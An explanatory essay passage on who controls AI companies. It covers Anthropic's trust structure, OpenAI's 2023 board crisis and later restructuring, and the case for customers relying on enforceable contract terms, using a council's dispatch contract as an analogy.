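The trustees serve one-year terms, can stay indefinitely and choose their own successors. A board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four directors and let employees vote on it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on that committee. The agreement governing the trust wasn't public as of early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

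This structure makes it hard for investors to force Anthropic to put profit first, which could also protect customers. How well this works depends largely on who the trustees are. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier called choosing them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also couldn't find a clear rule in the company's prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

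OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely on formal powers. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors protested, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but depended on staff it couldn't replace, much as Larkford depended on its provider.

OpenAI has since reorganised. Its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. These powers are part of an agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI can't drop them as easily as it could a policy of its own. But many people sit on both boards, and Stokel-Walker quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill as saying that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

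Even a perfectly governed company would leave its customers dependent on people they can't remove, so a customer gets more protection from a promise it can enforce itself. Suppose Larkford's first contract had required the provider to keep running dispatch at the old price, and to keep accepting audits, for eighteen months after either side ended the agreement. The council could have refused the 40% rise and used those months to hire and train new dispatchers. The provider might have charged a little more for such a clause in the first year, when two other firms still wanted the work.
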